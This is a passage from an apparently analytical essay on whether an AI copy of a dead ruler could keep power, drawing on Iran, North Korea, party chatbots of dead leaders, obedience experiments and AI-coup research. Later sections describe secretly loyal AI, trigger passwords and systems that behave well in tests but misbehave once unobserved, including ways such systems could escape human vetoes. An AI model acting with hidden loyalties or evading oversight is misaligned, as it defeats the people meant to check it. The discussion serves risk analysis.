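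A hardline member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, then described that other view on state television. He cited confidential letters from Khamenei, dated 5 April, 19 April and 24 May, and said they set eleven conditions for continuing the talks, including recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium. He argued that the memorandum broke those conditions. The broadcaster cut him off, announced legal action and accepted a director's resignation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian MP leaks Khamenei letters on US deal, sparks legal action*. Saeed Ajorloo, a political analyst involved in the talks, replied that Nabavian had distorted the letters and left out seventeen others. Another outlet, Fars, defended Nabavian and said the leader had allowed the agreement because officials insisted.

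Both sides accepted Khamenei's right to decide but disagreed about which letters showed his decision, and he didn't appear in public to settle the matter. The operators of an AI copy could easily quarrel in the same way, with a harder-line group leaking answers that the others had left out. The June message also suggests how useful a distant ruler can be, since officials got the agreement they wanted and the leader could avoid blame if it failed.

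In July, Araghchi said that a committee of six had led the nuclear talks, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. The committee made urgent decisions directly because the top leadership was sometimes hard to reach. The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) lists the members as the president, the speaker of parliament, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Araghchi and two people he did not name. Any government that relied on a slow or unavailable copy of its ruler would probably set up a similar committee, and its members might get used to deciding things themselves.

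Vatanka thinks Khamenei increasingly settles disagreements between institutions instead of directing everything himself. He expects this to make decisions slower and more cautious but the system more resilient, because it no longer depends on one person. Another analyst, Farzan Sabet, predicts that Khamenei's power will become even more subordinate to the Guards (Williams 2026, *Mojtaba Khamenei absence signals shifting role for Iran leader*). But Donald Trump and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in June that Khamenei was taking a bigger role (Gulf News, *Trump, Rubio say supreme leader taking bigger role*).

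Williams notes that disappearance is a familiar theme in Iran, where most people are Shia Muslims who believe that their twelfth imam went into hiding and will return. In the traditional account, four successive deputies carried the hidden imam's letters and collected religious dues on his behalf from 874 to 941. The letters included denunciations of people who falsely claimed to speak for him. But unlike a government, which has to win wars and pay salaries, the deputies led a religious community without an army, and believers had no practical way to test the imam's orders.

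Ordinary Iranians seem less patient than the officials. Aaj TV's *How the absence of Mojtaba Khamenei is becoming a liability for Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, says more than twenty of the people Reuters had contacted over several weeks raised the absence as a worry. A shopkeeper in Isfahan accepted the security reasons but said people needed to see that there was a leader and that he was running the country. The historian Ali Ansari told Reuters that the arrangement was "not sustainable in the long run". Salem, in *Iran’s new supreme leader is nowhere to be seen*, had suggested in the spring that the absence might be helping the regime to survive. Both could be right, since hiding makes a leader harder to kill or blame but also makes it harder for people to believe in him.

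By early December the arrangement had lasted nine months, much of it during a war or an uneasy truce. War can keep officials together because each fears what would happen if the regime fell, so it is hard to know whether they would accept an unseen leader as readily in peacetime.

### Where people kept obeying

Obedience lasted longest where a living person or group already had enough power to make people obey, and used the dead or unseen ruler's name to support that power. Kim Jong Il had the army, and the Inca families had their estates and a place in the nobility. In Iran, the Guards and the other institutions could keep governing while the leader was out of sight. In terms of the coordination example, officials could see which side the others were on without deciding whether the ruler had really spoken. The plotters around Qin Shi Huang's body had no open arrangement like this, so they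 had to hide his death.

The people who had to cooperate usually benefited too. The Inca families kept their land, North Korean officials kept their posts, and Iranian officials could pursue talks their leader had reportedly doubted. People defended dead rulers when a living one threatened these benefits, as Huascar did.

Regular public ceremonies probably helped sustain obedience. When attendants carried the mummies into the square, everyone in Cuzco could see that everyone else was treating them as lords. A constitution that names an eternal president and a television presenter who reads out the leader's messages have a similar effect, even on people with private doubts. Open doubters also faced punishment, so officials needed less confidence before they obeyed.

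Obedience doesn't seem to have required accurate knowledge of what the ruler would have wanted. North Korean officials accepted that the founder had wished for a nuclear-free peninsula, and they also accepted the bomb. This helps someone who wants to govern in a ruler's name but works against a ruler who wants to go on governing. None of these cases clearly shows officials carrying out a dead ruler's new order when it hurt them and no powerful living person wanted it. A copy would need this kind of obedience to overrule its operators.

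The Incas came closest to giving the dead a power base of their own. A modern ruler could imitate them by leaving the copy a large fortune and a staff whose salaries would end if anyone switched it off. The staff would have a strong reason to defend the copy against a new government, as the mummies' attendants did against Huascar. They would also announce the copy's decisions, as two people did for the mummy Pizarro described.

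## How have people received AI versions of dead political and business leaders?

Several political parties and at least one large company have used AI to speak as a dead leader. In the two best-documented cases, a Russian party promised that its AI would make political forecasts, and a Japanese company wanted its AI to help with business decisions.

### The Zhirinovsky chatbot

Vladimir Zhirinovsky led the ultranationalist Liberal Democratic Party of Russia (LDPR) for about thirty years. Its campaigns relied almost entirely on his theatrics, and he headed its candidate lists even in village elections. He died in April 2022. On the first anniversary of his death, his successor, Leonid Slutsky, announced a "political algorithm" that would answer questions based on Zhirinovsky's speeches (Roshchina, 2023, *Russians plan to create neural network based on dead right-wing politician*).

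The party demonstrated the result, a chatbot with Zhirinovsky's voice and a ghostly moving image of him, at the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2023, and presented it as able to predict the future. According to The Moscow Times, the party said it had trained the chatbot on more than 18,000 hours of speeches and interviews. That would be more than an hour and a half of recordings for every day of his thirty years as leader.

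At the forum, the chatbot answered a question about Ukraine by saying that the war would "continue until peace and the Russian people's safety are fully restored" and that Russian victory was inevitable. In another video it called Ukraine a "swamp full of traitors and Russophobes". Zhirinovsky could well have used those words, but he went into hospital with COVID-19 in early February 2022, and doctors put him into a coma a few days later, before the full-scale invasion began. He had predicted the invasion to within two days, but he apparently never commented on it in public after it started. The chatbot was therefore answering a new question, though an easy one for anyone who knew his views. The answers are also weak evidence of fidelity because Russia punishes people who "discredit" its army, so the party could hardly have exhibited a version of Zhirinovsky that had turned against the war.

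Meduza's *A Russian Nostradamus to rival The Simpsons* credits the idea for the Zhirinovsky chatbot to Ilya Gambashidze, a political strategist from outside Zhirinovsky's old circle whom the Kremlin's domestic policy team had found for Slutsky. The article calls the chatbot "primitive" and says it answers basic questions with Zhirinovsky's mannerisms. The party later parted ways with Gambashidze, as it did with most of its consultants.

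There is no sign that the chatbot ever set policy, and nobody in Meduza's article appeals to it. One of Meduza's sources described the new LDPR as a joint project of Slutsky, his deputy Maria Voropaeva and the Kremlin's domestic policy team. Slutsky controls the party's organisation and main finances. When Zhirinovsky's former lieutenants objected to Slutsky's leadership, they complained to the Kremlin. Slutsky removed two of them from the party's supreme council, and what influence they kept came from their own contacts in parliament and the Kremlin.

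The persona didn't constrain Slutsky either. Two years after the launch, he wanted to turn the LDPR into the "party of diplomacy", according to Meduza's *A kind of James Bond figure* (2025), although its founder, Zhirinovsky, had spent decades demonising the West. A consultant who works with the Kremlin complained to Meduza about posts boasting that Slutsky had reached a deal with the Kremlin, and said that Zhirinovsky would never have drawn attention to such a thing. A faithful persona might have made the same criticism, but Slutsky led the party that ran the persona.

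The LDPR got much more use out of the real Zhirinovsky than out of the AI version. It filled its congress with photographs, videos and cardboard cutouts of him, and Slutsky ran for president in 2024 on the slogan "Zhirinovsky's mission lives on". An official assigned to lift the party into second place in a regional parliament told Meduza that his team had flooded social media with Zhirinovsky's old clips and predictions, and that this had worked. Someone close to the party's leadership said the predictions were appealing because "you can find a prophecy from him for any situation". With that much material, a party can find genuine recordings of its founder to support almost anything, without using AI.

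In polls by the state-linked institute VTsIOM, the share of Russians who trusted Zhirinovsky rose from 60 percent in April 2022, the month he died, to 66 percent three years later. Among supporters of his party, the LDPR, it was 95 percent. These figures measure trust in the man, not opinions of the chatbot. That trust didn't help his successor, Slutsky, much, since he came last in the presidential election. The party may soon have fewer ways to use an AI version of its founder, because a committee of Russia's parliament has backed a ban on AI images of people in election campaigns, with an exception for candidates, the magazine Profile reported.

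### Panasonic's founder

Konosuke Matsushita, who founded the company now called Panasonic in 1918 and died in 1989, is still called the "god of management" by Japanese businesspeople. In November 2024 Panasonic announced an AI persona of him based on his writings, his speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings. Panasonic said that fewer and fewer people who had learned from Matsushita in person were left. It also hoped to develop the persona further to help with business decisions, according to The Japan Times. The early demonstrations were less ambitious. When asked whether living well means living long, the persona answered that one should "remember the spirit of youth", according to Fortune's *Japan’s ‘god of management’ has come back as an AI avatar* (2024).

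*「松下幸之助」再現AIシステムの開発*, a Japanese conference paper by the developers (大西, 高岸 and colleagues, 2025), describes how the Matsushita AI works. One model turns the user's speech into text, a second writes the reply, and two more produce the voice and the moving face. For the replies, the team relied on retrieval and instructions. They put Matsushita's sayings into standard modern Japanese, removed duplicates, and, for each saying, generated one question it could plausibly answer. When a user asks something, the software retrieves the ten best-matching sayings and gives them to the model. An earlier version used five and produced short, abstract replies. The team also lowered the video quality to make it faster, reasoning that nobody expects sharp pictures of a man from Matsushita's time.

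Eight people from Panasonic's history office and the PHP Institute, which Matsushita founded, scored the persona from 1 to 5 over three rounds. Some had studied his work or learned from him directly.

| | First version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies are historically accurate | 2.70 | 3.90 |
| Replies use Matsushita's characteristic language | 3.06 | 4.45 |
| Replies are a suitable length | 3.51 | 4.60 |
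| Voice sounds like Matsushita | 2.79 | 3.58 |
| Speed of speech is right | 3.35 | 3.96 |

The eight evaluators knew the subject well and clearly preferred the final version. But the developers had used their comments to improve it, so the final scores partly reflect that the developers had followed those comments. The final replies were also better at sounding like Matsushita than at being accurate, much as the imitation of Daniel Dennett could fool experts without expressing what Dennett believed.

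In the paper, the first version says enthusiasm matters most in management, and the final version says respect for people does. Between the two, the developers had told the model to prioritize sayings about certain ideas, including respect for people. Matsushita praised both qualities in his lifetime, so neither answer misrepresents him. But the engineers changed what the model put first by changing its instructions, and the experts rated the new version higher.

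None of the tests involved a business decision. By March 2025 the developers were suggesting that the persona could be used to pass on company philosophy, educate people and preserve culture. Their paper doesn't mention the earlier hope that it would help managers make decisions. Panasonic doesn't seem to have announced since then that the persona has contributed to a decision.

Soon afterwards, in May 2025, Panasonic said it would cut about 10,000 jobs. One of the best-known stories about Matsushita, its founder, is that he refused to dismiss anyone when sales collapsed in the winter of 1929. He halved production, kept everyone on full pay and had the staff help sell the unsold stock. A persona built from his words could easily have produced this story in response to the cuts, but that wouldn't prove he would have opposed them, since he might have judged a global company in 2025 differently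 from a small one in 1929. If Panasonic's managers asked the persona about the cuts, they didn't publish its answer.

### Campaign speeches by the dead

Political parties in India and Indonesia have made simpler use of dead leaders, writing a speech and having software supply the leader's face and voice. Living people choose every word, so these are not copies that make their own judgements.

In January 2024 an AI version of M. Karunanidhi appeared on a screen at a book launch in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Karunanidhi had led the DMK party and served five terms as the state's chief minister before he died in 2018. The speech praised the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, the current chief minister. A month later the rival AIADMK released a recording in the voice of its former leader J. Jayalalithaa, who had died in 2016. The party used it to ask people to support Edappadi K. Palaniswami,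 whom she had never endorsed. Palaniswami had won a fight for control of the party after her death and had his rival expelled. That rival, O. Panneerselvam, used to stand in for her as chief minister.

In Indonesia, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party posted an AI-generated video in which Suharto, the general who ruled the country for 32 years and died in 2008, asks people to vote for the party's candidates. The video had more than four million views on X within weeks. Some Indonesians objected to a party reviving a dictator to win votes.

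The election results don't show whether such speeches work. Golkar's vote rose from about 12 to 15 percent in February 2024, but the party was also backing the popular Prabowo Subianto for president. In Tamil Nadu that spring, both sides used AI versions of dead leaders, and the DMK and its allies won all 39 seats while the AIADMK won none. The AI leaders also asked very little of voters. Someone who already supported Golkar, for example, could do as the AI Suharto asked without giving anything up.

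A dead leader's family can sometimes object to an AI version. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped users of its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. In Karunanidhi's case, the son who might have objected led the party, and the speech praised him.

### Leaders in prison

People can ask a living leader whether a message is genuine. Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison in December 2023 when his party played a four-minute speech in an AI imitation of his voice at an online rally. Khan had sent notes through his lawyers, and the party expanded them in his style. Shortly before the February 2024 election, a fake recording appeared in which Khan seemed to call for a boycott. The party said the recording was false, and it could still check with Khan through his lawyers. Candidates backed by the party won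 more seats than any other group. If Khan had been dead, the party could still have denied the recording, but a rival faction could have insisted that he would have wanted a boycott.

24 Orë's *Politico e krahason Veliajn me Imran Khan dhe Bolsonaron* (2026) compares Khan with a more recent case, Erion Veliaj, the mayor of the Albanian capital, Tirana. Veliaj has been in detention since February 2025, awaiting trial on corruption charges that he denies. In October 2026 he posted an Instagram video in which an AI version of him spoke in front of the Albanian and city flags. The avatar promised free school meals, according to Stanciuc's *Tirana mayor Erion Veliaj uses AI avatar to address voters from jail* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Albanian Mayor Leads From Prison With Help From an AI Avatar* (2026) reports that the video, which Instagram labelled as AI content, divided opinion in Albania.

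The Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta went further, with a headline saying that the mayor was running the city through an AI avatar, but its article only describes a video in which he says that AI had copied his face. The Macedonian newspaper Vecer made much the same claim, but it also explains how he governs. Veliaj is still legally the mayor, and from detention he signs documents and has appointed two deputies. His authority over the city's staff comes from his office and his signature, which he would have without the avatar.

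In another AI video on 6 November, Veliaj called his detention political and claimed his removal from office was unconstitutional, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Më mbajnë në paraburgim politik prej 20 muajsh*. So far he has used the avatar to make promises and complaints, which don't require anyone to obey him. A dead mayor's avatar could make the same speeches, but it couldn't sign a deputy's appointment.

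### What surveys and experiments have found

These cases show what organisations did with AI leaders, but give little evidence of how ordinary people or employees felt about them. Researchers have run experiments on parts of this question, mostly with living leaders.

People find it hard to tell a good imitation from the original. For *The Wade Test* (2024), Prithwiraj Choudhury, Bart Vanneste and Amirhossein Zohrehvand trained a model on past messages from Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier. About a hundred of his employees tried to work out which answers were his, and were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For *Large Language Models Can Impersonate Politicians and Other Public Figures* (2024), Steffen Herbold and colleagues had 948 British people rate answers to questions from a televised debate programme. The participants rated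 the AI imitations as more authentic and relevant than the real panellists' answers.

But Foster's employees rated an answer as less helpful when they thought AI had written it, even if Foster had written it himself. For a dead ruler, this result matters more than the first, because everyone would know that any new order came from the copy, so it could not avoid being seen as less helpful by passing as the ruler.

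Consent makes a large difference to whether people accept a copy of a dead person. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead*, Masaki Iwasaki (2023) described to American adults a woman in her twenties who had died in a car crash, and asked whether her family and friends should have a digital version of her made. 58 percent found it acceptable when the story said she had agreed to this while alive, compared with 3 percent when it said she had refused. Changing that one sentence moved answers by about two points on a five-point scale, which is a very large effect. People who discussed the personas of Zhang Xuefeng also argued about consent. A ruler who wanted a copy could meet this condition by signing a document, though about four in ten people would apparently still object. However, the experiment concerned a private person whose copy would only talk to people who missed her.

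A party that uses a dead leader deceptively may not lose much support. *Deceptive Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Elections Strengthen Support for AI Ban* (Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke, 2024) draws on surveys and experiments with 7,635 Americans. Participants strongly disliked deceptive uses of AI in campaigns. Hearing about them increased support for stopping AI development, but didn't make participants think much worse of the party responsible.

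Opinions about AI making government decisions depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Majorities in Europe (51 percent) and China (75 percent) were in favour, while 60 percent of Americans were against. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 Americans in June 2025, most said AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country. People may have liked the idea of an algorithm in parliament mainly because it meant fewer politicians, so their support may not extend to a copy of a ruler, which would be a politician.

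People seem more comfortable with AI in government when elected humans stay involved. For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 Germans to judge different ways of setting the EU's budget. Participants rated the process and results about equally legitimate whether politicians decided alone or with an AI system, but less legitimate when AI decided alone. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an experiment about AI in tax, welfare and policing. Hearing that AI made government more efficient increased people's trust but reduced their sense of control. When they also heard that its decisions could be hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both fell sharply. A ruler who sets up an AI copy to govern forever wants its decisions to be hard to reverse,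 so people who knew this would probably trust it less. A regime could keep quiet about the risks, but its opponents would have every reason to point them out.

At least one official has reacted warmly to an AI version of a dead person while making a serious decision. In May 2025 a court in Arizona watched an AI video of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021. In the video he forgave the man who killed him. The judge knew that Pelkey's sister had written the words, but he told the family that he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness as genuine. He then sentenced the driver to ten and a half years, which was the sentence the family wanted and a year more than prosecutors had asked for. The video may have moved the judge without changing the sentence, and he could respond to it as he liked without consequences for himself.

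### Orders that cost something

Participants in these surveys and experiments only gave opinions or ratings, so the results don't show whether people would obey an AI version of a dead leader if obeying meant losing money, a job or a friend. Participants also weren't asked what they expected other people to do. In the earlier example of officials choosing between a copy and a former minister, that expectation mattered more than anyone's opinion of the copy.

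Experiments with robots come closer, because the participants had to do something unpleasant. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had 27 people rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. When participants wanted to stop, either a person or a small humanoid robot told them to go on. With the person in charge, 86 percent continued to the end, compared with 46 percent with the robot. Some of those who obeyed the robot argued with it first or suspected it was broken.

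A Polish team found no such gap. Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to Robot*, repeated part of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give someone else what they falsely believe are electric shocks. Twenty people took their instructions from a robot and twenty from a human. In each group, 18 pressed all ten shock buttons. With groups this small, the true rate of full obedience to the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent.

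The participants had come to a university laboratory run by living scientists, and they probably assumed that the scientists wanted them to obey the robots. This resembles the historical cases, in which people followed a dead ruler's orders when someone powerful and alive backed them. The experiments don't show what people would have done if the scientists had told them to ignore the robots. The consequences of obeying also fell mostly on a stranger in the Polish experiment and amounted to boredom in the Canadian one, whereas a general who obeys an AI copy of a dead ruler may risk being shot.

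Researchers could get closer to the real question without endangering anyone. They could give each member of a group some money, then have an AI version of a founder the group respects order everyone to give up half. A living leader would tell them to keep it all. If people on the losing side also lost a lot of money, each participant would have to guess what the others would do, as the general would.

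## Could AI enforcement make followers' belief unnecessary?

The people who obeyed a mummy's attendants, an unseen leader or a laboratory robot could all have refused. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks who might refuse orders they thought illegal, mad or too dangerous. If AI systems loyal to a copy of a dead ruler did this work, the copy could enforce its orders even on people who thought it was a fraud. Few human officials would be left, so they would no longer have to guess what the others would do.

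Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make a similar argument about living leaders. They describe people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power. One of their examples is from October 1973, when Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. Loyal AI systems would remove even this imperfect check. The paper's argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and weapons design, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers.

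### Open and secret loyalty

Davidson and colleagues call AI systems "singularly loyal" when they serve just one person or a small group. Human supporters can be just as devoted, but a leader has to earn and keep their support, whereas an AI system's loyalty would come from its training.

AI systems can be openly loyal to a head of state. In one scenario, a military under threat hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president insists that government AI put presidential orders first.

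A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues report that simple versions are already possible in models whose weights anyone can download, and that tests that look only at a model's behaviour can miss them. They also mention a leading public model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. If AI systems build their own successors, one secretly loyal generation could pass its loyalty to the next through training, until such systems reached the army.

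A ruler who already commands the army has little need for secrecy while alive. But secrecy could help the ruler keep power after death, because generals who would never accept an army that obeyed a dead man might accept one they believed obeyed the constitution.

### What the systems should do when the ruler dies

A system loyal to a living person can ask that person what to do. When the person dies, the system needs another instruction, and there are at least four candidates.

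| Instruction | What happens after the death | Main weakness for the ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the named heir | A living person takes command | The heir can drop the ruler's policies, and gains from an early death |
| Obey the copy | The copy issues new orders | The copy's operator may end up commanding the army |
| Follow the last written orders | The systems apply a fixed text to new events | The text won't cover everything, so the systems have to guess |
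| Stop | The systems shut down or stand aside | The ruler's power ends, and the country may be defenceless |

A ruler's last written orders can conflict with those of his chosen heir, as happened after Hitler's death. His political testament of 29 April 1945 named Admiral Karl Dönitz as president and called on the new government to continue the war. Hitler killed himself the next day, and about a week later Dönitz's government surrendered. Machines told to follow the testament rather than the heir would have kept fighting.

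Only the second instruction clearly lets the ruler issue new orders after death. The others may still appeal to a ruler who fears being murdered. For example, if the army stops working when the ruler dies, an heir who kills the ruler can't use it.

The systems also have to detect the ruler's death. A plotter could fake it to make them switch their loyalty early, or hide it, as the First Emperor's courtiers reportedly did, and go on giving orders in the ruler's name. If the systems recognise the ruler by a password, anyone who learns it can command them. This danger depends on the kind of loyalty the systems have. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes models that wait for a narrow trigger from models that judge for themselves when to help their principal. The second kind can't be taken over with one stolen password, but once the principal is dead, it becomes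 a preference model with the power to enforce its predictions of what that person would have wanted.

The ruler has to settle all this while alive. If the systems have no instructions for what to do after the ruler dies, their behaviour will depend on how they generalise from their training, and the police robots might follow the heir while the drones follow the copy. The heir could not fix this by ordering the systems to obey, because the order would work only if they already obeyed the heir.

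Few rulers could write or check the instruction that tells the AI systems whom to obey after the ruler's death, so they would have to trust engineers to do it. Rulers could test the systems by simulating their own death and seeing whom the systems obeyed, much as *AGI and Lock-in* recommends simulating crises to test loyalty. But they would have to trust engineers to build the simulation too. The engineers would also know before anyone else who was going to control the army, which would make them valuable to a plotter.

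### The people who can still switch it off

Suppose AI police patrol the capital, but people still run the power stations, supply the chips and maintain the weapons. The copy needs these people to keep working, but they don't have to believe in it. They may work only for their pay or out of fear. Some of them may live abroad. Most dictatorships can't make the most advanced chips, and the companies that can depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A foreign government could therefore cut off the copy's supply of replacement chips, though its existing ones might last for years.

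A regime could seize power long before it had automated everything. Davidson and colleagues point out that sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. A few loyal machines might be enough if the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. But after a conventional coup, the winners can govern through the existing officials. A copy of a ruler would have to keep collecting taxes and repairing roads for decades, which would require either people's cooperation or machines that could do the work.

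Suppose a government of a million employees automates all but 200 jobs. The remaining staff maintain the data centres, repair the robots and control access to the models. Two hundred people working in the same few buildings could agree on a revolt much more easily than a million officials could. The regime could watch them closely and pay them extremely well, but it couldn't function without them. They could refuse to work, and anyone able to retrain the AI could make it obey someone else. This small staff might therefore replace the copy as the real government.

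The regime would want to automate those jobs as well, partly because it feared a revolt and partly because, when machines do most of a process, the few steps left to people delay the rest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80 percent of the time waiting for human input. Competing armies would face similar pressure to remove the people who slow them down.

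Humans lose their veto only when machines can also mine the metals, generate the power, make the chips and repair one another, because a strike would then achieve nothing. A regime wouldn't need all of this on the day the ruler died, because it could use a short period of security to prepare a longer one. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In the early years, though, the copy would depend on people who were building their own replacements, and they might see a reason to delay.

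Full automation could also make the copy unnecessary. In North Korea and Iran, the name of a dead or unseen leader was useful to living people who needed others to obey. A small group with a completely loyal robot army would have much less use for a leader's name. The copy would keep power only if the machines obeyed it rather than the group.

### How much AI can do unaided

AI agents do much more work without help than they did at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the use of coding agents in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

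| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% finished without human help | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Governments would need much higher rates because their work consists of long chains of tasks. If each of five tasks in a chain had an independent 46 percent chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 2 percent of the time. At 79 percent per task, it would succeed 31 percent of the time. These estimates are too pessimistic because agents can retry failed tasks, but someone or something has to notice the failure first.

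People also still make the main decisions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Pistillo and colleagues find that people at AI companies still control the most consequential decisions, but report that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that leading companies expect to be able to remove people from the process entirely in 2027 or 2028.

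The human veto can weaken before it disappears. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and its staff review about 50 of them. People who see so little may be able to stop a system but not know when they should. The last 200 employees of an automated government could be in the same position.

All these figures come from companies that write software, but a state also needs mechanics, miners and electricians. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they say robots must still improve significantly to match people at every task. So programmers might lose their veto well before electricians do.

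### Rivals and saboteurs

Loyal machines don't protect a regime from a stronger neighbour. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and even perfectly obedient German soldiers would have had to win the war to save it. An AI copy of the ruler adds another weakness, because a rival that stole its weights could test threats and offers on it before making them, just as its operators could.

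Davidson and colleagues accept that outside powers could prevent lock-in if the leaders of a coup controlled only one state, but add that countries might also lock in treaties not to interfere with one another. MacAskill describes how two countries could train their military and police AI to obey such a treaty and inspect each other's models to check. Inspectors would need to read a model's goals from its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably. Without such a treaty, even a regime with obedient AI police would need to dominate the world or be much easier to defend than to attack.

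Citizens who can't hurt the regime by striking could still cut cables or attack data centres. Spare copies of its AI systems would limit the damage, and *AGI and Lock-in* says a dominant regime could also assign an AI to watch each person. The paper roughly estimates that renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, and watching a country of 10 million would cost $876 billion. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the bill would fall to under $9 billion, which a rich automated state could easily pay.

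MacAskill suggests that a regime may not even need AI enforcement if it designs most of its inhabitants to support its rule. The regime would then rely on belief again, but it would have produced that belief itself.

Hacking is a harder problem. If a whole army runs on similar software, an attacker could use one flaw to disable it or take control of it. Human soldiers have different weaknesses, so no single trick works on all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need. Using several unrelated models would reduce the risk, but the regime would have to make each of them loyal and keep them from fighting one another.

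### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Disobedience sometimes saves a country from its ruler. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, railways and factories. Many officials and officers, including his armaments minister, Albert Speer, delayed the order or ignored it, but machines built to obey him would have carried it out.

MacAskill argues that advanced AI would forecast events much better, so leaders would rarely lose power through a blunder. Loyal AI systems would also have no reason to hide the bad news that frightened officials conceal, which could prevent a famine that starts with false harvest reports. But better forecasts and honest reports wouldn't have stopped Hitler from ordering the destruction of the bridges, because he knew the order would ruin the country. A faithful copy of a stubborn ruler would also ignore good advice about as often as the ruler did.

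The regime could let its machines refuse catastrophic orders. Someone would then have to define "catastrophic" in advance, and the machines would become a check on the copy, much as soldiers were on the living ruler. A ruler who wanted total obedience would have to accept the risk that the machines would fully carry out the copy's worst decision.

### Machines loyal to nobody

The argument depends on engineers being able to make AI systems loyal to a chosen person or copy, which they can't yet do reliably. Pistillo and colleagues report that the alignment problem was still unsolved in late 2026. Some agents have tried to hack government websites and other companies. Standard tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

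The AI systems in a ruler's army might seem loyal in every test and then pursue some aim of their own once the ruler was dead and they ran the power stations. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that if the alignment problem remains unsolved, misaligned AI will probably run the world.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several protections for a regime with enough time to prepare them. Systems that have learned little since their original training would supervise those that have learned a lot, and could stop any dangerous action. Testers would present the systems with false emergencies and look inside the models for signs of deception. They also see a gap in this scheme, because a system could wait to misbehave until it met a situation that testers lack the resources to fake, such as one that unfolds over many years. For example, a regime could easily fake the news of a ruler's death but would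 struggle to simulate the ten years of government that follow.

Replacing old models with new ones would add to the risk. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing its loyalty on intact to the next, the chance that the loyalty survives twenty handovers is about 36 percent. At 99 percent per handover, it is 82 percent. The regime could avoid handovers by never replacing its original models, but only if no rival was building better ones.

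## Would a copy be the ruler, and would it have any right to rule?

Loyal machines could make people obey a copy whether or not it was the ruler. Its supporters would probably still want to argue that it is the ruler, is therefore still in charge, and therefore deserves obedience. But being the same person, holding the office and having a right to rule are separate things. Edward VIII was the same man the day after he abdicated in December 1936, but the office of king had passed to George VI. A general who seizes the presidency in a coup may hold the office in practice without anyone having a duty to obey him.

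### Is the copy the same person?

On the bodily view, a person is a living human animal and lasts only as long as the animal does. The philosopher Eric Olson defends this view in *The Human Animal* (1997). One argument is that the animal sitting on the throne has a working brain, so it thinks. If the ruler were something other than this animal, there would be two thinkers on the throne, but there seems to be only one. The animal is dead by the time engineers slice its brain for scanning, so on this view no emulation could be the ruler, however accurate, and neither could an AI persona.

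John Locke gave the best-known argument on the other side in the 1690s. He imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler, along with the prince's memories. Locke thought everyone would see that the person in the cobbler's body was the prince. People who share this intuition usually hold some version of the psychological-continuity view, which says that a person continues to exist as long as the right mental links continue.

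Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a detailed version of the view that psychological links make someone the same person over time. The links include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and keeping a belief or a character trait. Parfit called two days of a life strongly connected if at least half the usual number of links hold between them. An old man may remember nothing of being five, but overlapping chains of strongly connected days still join him to the boy he was. The links also need the right kind of cause, so a man who has Napoleon's "memories" because a hypnotist suggested them isn't Napoleon.

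An emulation would do well by this standard if the scan worked. It would have most of the ruler's memories and plans, and it would have them because the ruler's brain did. Parfit thought that any cause would do, but some philosophers accept only the normal one, a brain that goes on existing, and would still say that the ruler had died.

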